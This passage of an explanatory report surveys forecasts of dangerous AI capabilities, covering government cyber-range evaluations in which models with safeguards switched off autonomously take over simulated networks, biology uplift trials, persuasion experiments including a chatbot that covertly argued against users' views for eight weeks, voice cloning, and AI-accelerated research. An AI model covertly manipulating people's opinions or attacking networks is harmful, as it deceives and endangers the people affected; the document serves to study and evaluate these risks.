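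The two-part model has not been refuted as clearly. METR's November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially, which counts against a plateau since July, but METR had also changed its tasks. Ge and colleagues present their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and they could answer that a new breakthrough has arrived. That answer would be convincing only if somebody had said beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, because otherwise the model can explain either outcome.

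### What can be forecast, and how far ahead

The inputs to AI are the easiest to predict. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and projects that the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times as much as those of 2025. The GPT-3 case suggests that such a trend can predict when a model of a given size will appear to within about a year, provided laboratories are still willing to pay for it.

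Forecasters can predict scores about a year ahead on a test where models are already improving, usually to within 5 to 15 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues' errors and the error in the MMLU forecast for 2022 were in that range. Errors can be much larger when scores start low, as in the MATH forecast for 2022, which was off by nearly 40 points. Averages over many tests are steadier, but their uncertainty also grows quickly. The joint scale, extended to October 2028, gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30.

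Forecasters can sometimes tell which field will advance faster over the next few years, though the 2016 survey and the 2019 projection each got an important part of the order backwards. Forecasts also don't all err in the same direction. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* considers what would follow if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace.

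Every method has done badly at predicting when a new ability will first appear. Epoch AI's report gave proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which larger models had so far shown little improvement, and it rightly declined to give a date. Two months later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, within the first year.

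Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so this doesn't prove the experts wrong. But there had been warning signs in contest mathematics, a related skill. AI systems had won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad while failing its hardest problem, and in July 2026 several of them got a perfect score, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. This progress suggested that AI would also get better at research mathematics, but not that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved four months later. Anyone preparing for the first appearance of a capability, including those who forecast biological risk, has to plan for a range of years rather than a single date.

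## What can these explanations say about dangerous capabilities?

Governments and AI companies closely watch a few abilities that could cause harm: breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological weapons, persuading people, impersonating them, and speeding up AI research. The explanations can't predict when any of these abilities will emerge, but they may show which to expect early.

A rough profile of each ability has four inputs: whether training data exist, whether a program can easily check an attempt, how much compute developers use, and whether the work needs perception or physical skill. The table covers all except compute.

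| Capability | Training data | Checking an attempt | Physical skill | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Public code and writing about security | A program can check whether the attack worked | None | Early and fast |
| AI research | Papers and code | Easy for a benchmark score, hard for the choice of a good question | None | Fast on well-specified tasks |
| Biological weapons | Many papers, few recordings of hands at work | Easy for written questions, slow for experiments | A lot | Knowledge early, laboratory work late |
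| Persuasion | Plenty of arguments and conversations | Only people's reactions, which vary | None in writing | Later than cyber attack |
| Impersonation | Huge numbers of recordings | A program can compare a fake with real recordings | None | Early |

Training compute differs little between the rows, because most of these abilities belong to the same general models. The compute spent on each attempt differs more. A model can make good use of hours of extra computing if it can test whether its last idea worked, but not if it has to wait a week for cells to grow.

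Most of the results below were known before anyone filled in this table, so the profile is not a real forecast. The cases that fit it badly are therefore the most informative.

### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can take over simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

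That network was small and weakly defended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier ranges had a deliberately planted weak path for the model to find, but this one did not, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much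 longer.

The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic security software, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions. One standard protection was off for technical reasons, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, so it was unlike most companies' systems. But AISI noted that the models could have done better with a larger budget, better tools or a human guide.

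The jump from 0% to 100% partly reflects all-or-nothing scoring. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports a smaller change in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Sol solved 14% of easy challenges and 17% of hard ones, while Astra solved 63% and 39%. Those are still very large gains between successive models, although neither solved any challenges in the top category.

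A model qualifies for OpenAI's highest risk rating for hacking, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second condition, though a real target would have had defenders. Irregular's results suggest that the first is further off.

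AI cyber capabilities have grown faster than trend estimates predicted. AISI measures the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. That raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

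So the profile is right about cyber attack, which improved about as fast as programming. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks the skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If that's right, models can get better at attacking networks without being trained to do it, and an evaluator who watched only for such training would miss the main cause.

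### Knowing biology and doing it

Biology is a good test of the profile because it combines written knowledge, which suits language models, with manual work, which doesn't.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The respondents estimated the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how various AI abilities would change that chance.

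One of these abilities was matching a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in virology laboratories. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. Participants in the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected AI to take until 2030 to acquire such abilities, but OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists within months of the survey.

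The forecast date was about five years too late. The forecast concerned written questions with known answers, in a field with a large scientific literature, and language models had been improving quickly on such tests.

A written test is weak evidence of whether a beginner with a chatbot can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 of them had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus.

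Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI made beginners much more likely to finish. But so few people finished that the data are also compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. For growing cells, the success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility of no benefit. They chose that analysis after seeing the results. People with AI also got further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

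Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. This fits the data explanation, because much of laboratory skill is in how people move their hands, which videos can show and written protocols mostly leave out. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they made frequent factual errors in a task that required careful analysis.

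The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that generalists with strong forecasting records were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. They also thought the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. In the earlier survey, the median expert had expected the likelihood to rise fivefold if AI merely matched virologists on a written test. The two groups answered different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier experts seem to have treated a good test score as almost equivalent to practical help.

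The trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have become more worried since. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in the model's system card (September 2026). In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump before it happened. These judgements concern knowledge and planning as much as manual skill, so they don't contradict the trial. Only a new trial could show whether current models help beginners more than the mid-2025 models did.

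### Thirteen points in fourteen minutes

Persuasion fits the profile badly. No program can check whether an argument changed somebody's mind, people react very differently to the same words, and confirming a lasting effect takes months. On that basis, AI should have become good at cyberattacks before persuasion, but it out-argued experts before it could break into a hardened network.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They had weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes for doing well. The figures below are percentage-point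 shifts in agreement compared with people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

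AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

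Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their minds, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. This is a correlation between group averages, and longer answers could persuade for other reasons, but people were also bad at noticing which claims were false.

AI could therefore become persuasive without much training on people's reactions. Its persuasiveness, as measured, came mostly from knowing facts and arguments, which it had learned from text, and from typing faster than anyone. The profile was wrong to treat persuasion as a separate skill that needs its own feedback.

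In another experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects faded, however. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the opinion experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation.

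Slow, covert persuasion looks weaker still. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

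How easily results can be checked may still matter for lasting influence. A developer could measure immediate changes of opinion thousands of times a day and train a model to increase them, though each measurement would be noisy. Training for a change that lasts ten months would mean waiting ten months for every result. On the evidence so far, AI is good at producing the immediate changes that developers could measure quickly, but much less impressive at producing lasting ones.

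The experiments also paid people to have a long conversation with a stranger. In ordinary life, getting someone's attention for 14 minutes may be harder than persuading them once they are listening.

### Voices and faces

Feedback is easier to get for impersonation, because a voice generator can train by comparing its output with recordings of real people. Google's Tacotron 2 nearly matched professional recordings in 2017, but only in the one voice it was trained on. A fraudster needs to copy a particular person's voice from a short sample.

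*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. People correctly sorted real from fake about 62% of the time for audio and 57% for video, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with the 50% expected from guessing. The fakes varied in age and quality, so the averages can't show precisely when fakes became too good for people to detect reliably.

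*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner result for voices. People who heard short recordings judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real ones, a difference too small to help someone on the phone recognize a clone. By that standard, listeners could no longer tell cloned voices from real ones by 2025, and viewers were close to guessing about fake video by 2024.

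These dates apply to short recordings played to strangers. Faking a live call with somebody's mother is much harder, since she can ask a question that only her child could answer. Voice impersonation met a narrow standard early, as speech recognition did, but holding a conversation in the faked voice depends on language models.

### Speeding up the laboratories

In AI research, a program can check whether a change speeds up training or raises a benchmark score, but nobody can quickly judge whether a research question is worth pursuing.

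METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research. It examined internal data on models, computing and employees, and interviewed about 15 people. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

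METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. If that is right, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as it was before October 2025.

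Both figures could be quite wrong. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4. This reduction could mean that the measurements understated how capable Anthropic's older models were, or that its newer models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' are. Most of METR's best evidence is also missing from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers.

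The result only weakly supports the profile. METR found acceleration on tasks with clear answers, as the profile predicts, but those are also the tasks where researchers can measure it. Research that depends on judgement could be speeding up without anyone noticing, or hardly speeding up at all.

Even so, this ability matters more for forecasting than the others because it changes how quickly they arrive. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a level of performance once expected in two years would take about 13 months. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Forecasts based on trends from before late 2025 are therefore likely to give dates that are too late, at least for tasks that a program can mark.

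Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

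Asking employees is a poor way to detect such a crossing. In May, METR concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and previous METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### Leaving out the dangerous texts

If a model gets an ability from its training data, removing that data should remove the ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They used automatic filters to remove texts about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects than models trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated tests.

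The knowledge was also hard to restore, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. Protections added by training a finished model to forget or refuse failed more than ten times sooner. Resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify.

The method has a serious gap, though. The filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the input, as a search engine might. Filtering limits what a model remembers from training, but the model can still use new facts from a document it is given, through in-context learning.

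The experiment also used models far smaller than the leading ones. A larger model might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, just as the large CLIP-style model often recognised concepts even when researchers could find no training examples of them.

Filtering training data suits biology much better than cyber attacks. The most dangerous biological knowledge is fairly specialised, so a developer can remove it without losing much else. If AISI is right that hacking skill comes from general progress in programming, a developer would have to remove much of what makes the model useful. There is also no obvious set of texts that a developer could remove to make a model unpersuasive but still knowledgeable.

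### Thresholds that allow for jumps

Evaluators can get earlier warning by measuring partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, so a pass-or-fail test would have scored it at zero, but it completed half the steps on average. In the biology trial, too, the groups differed consistently in how many steps they completed, a difference that did not show up in the completion rate.

A run of failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is:

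P(all fail) = (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts still has a 5% chance of failing ten in a row. A ten-attempt test would usually miss a success rate of 5%, yet someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators should therefore give models as many attempts, and as much computing, as a determined attacker could pay for. AISI found that models were still improving on The Last Ones when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

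The inputs are worth tracking because warning signs could appear there well before a model's test scores rise. For biology, the profile suggests watching for large collections of recorded laboratory work and for models that can follow a person's hands on camera, since these would supply what written protocols leave out. For persuasion, a warning sign would be a company that trains models on people's changes of opinion, especially if it follows the same people for months.

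A threshold must also allow for progress between tests. By AISI's February estimate, the length of cyber tasks that models can handle grows about 2.4-fold every six months. A laboratory that tests twice a year would therefore have to act when its model is at less than half the dangerous level. Even this margin assumes a steady trend, but AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by about 40% in three months.

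OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted a rule that partly deals with this. OpenAI scaled up its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra before release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has seen. Under either rule, the company doesn't have to wait for proof, which may arrive only after the model has the ability. But the company still makes the judgement itself, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic may have made it several months late.

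Judging by the trial, anyone who took o3's virology score as proof that beginners could now make viruses would have been wrong about the models of mid-2025. Extra safeguards adopted on that basis would have frustrated legitimate researchers for little benefit. When an ability depends on manual skill, it would make sense for a high score on the written test to trigger both a hands-on trial and temporary precautions, which could be relaxed if the trial finds no effect.

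For purely digital abilities, there is less time to check. A company's safeguards also protect people only while the company controls the model. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If they do, defenders will have less than a year between the first model that can break into a hardened network and one that can do the same and that anybody can download.
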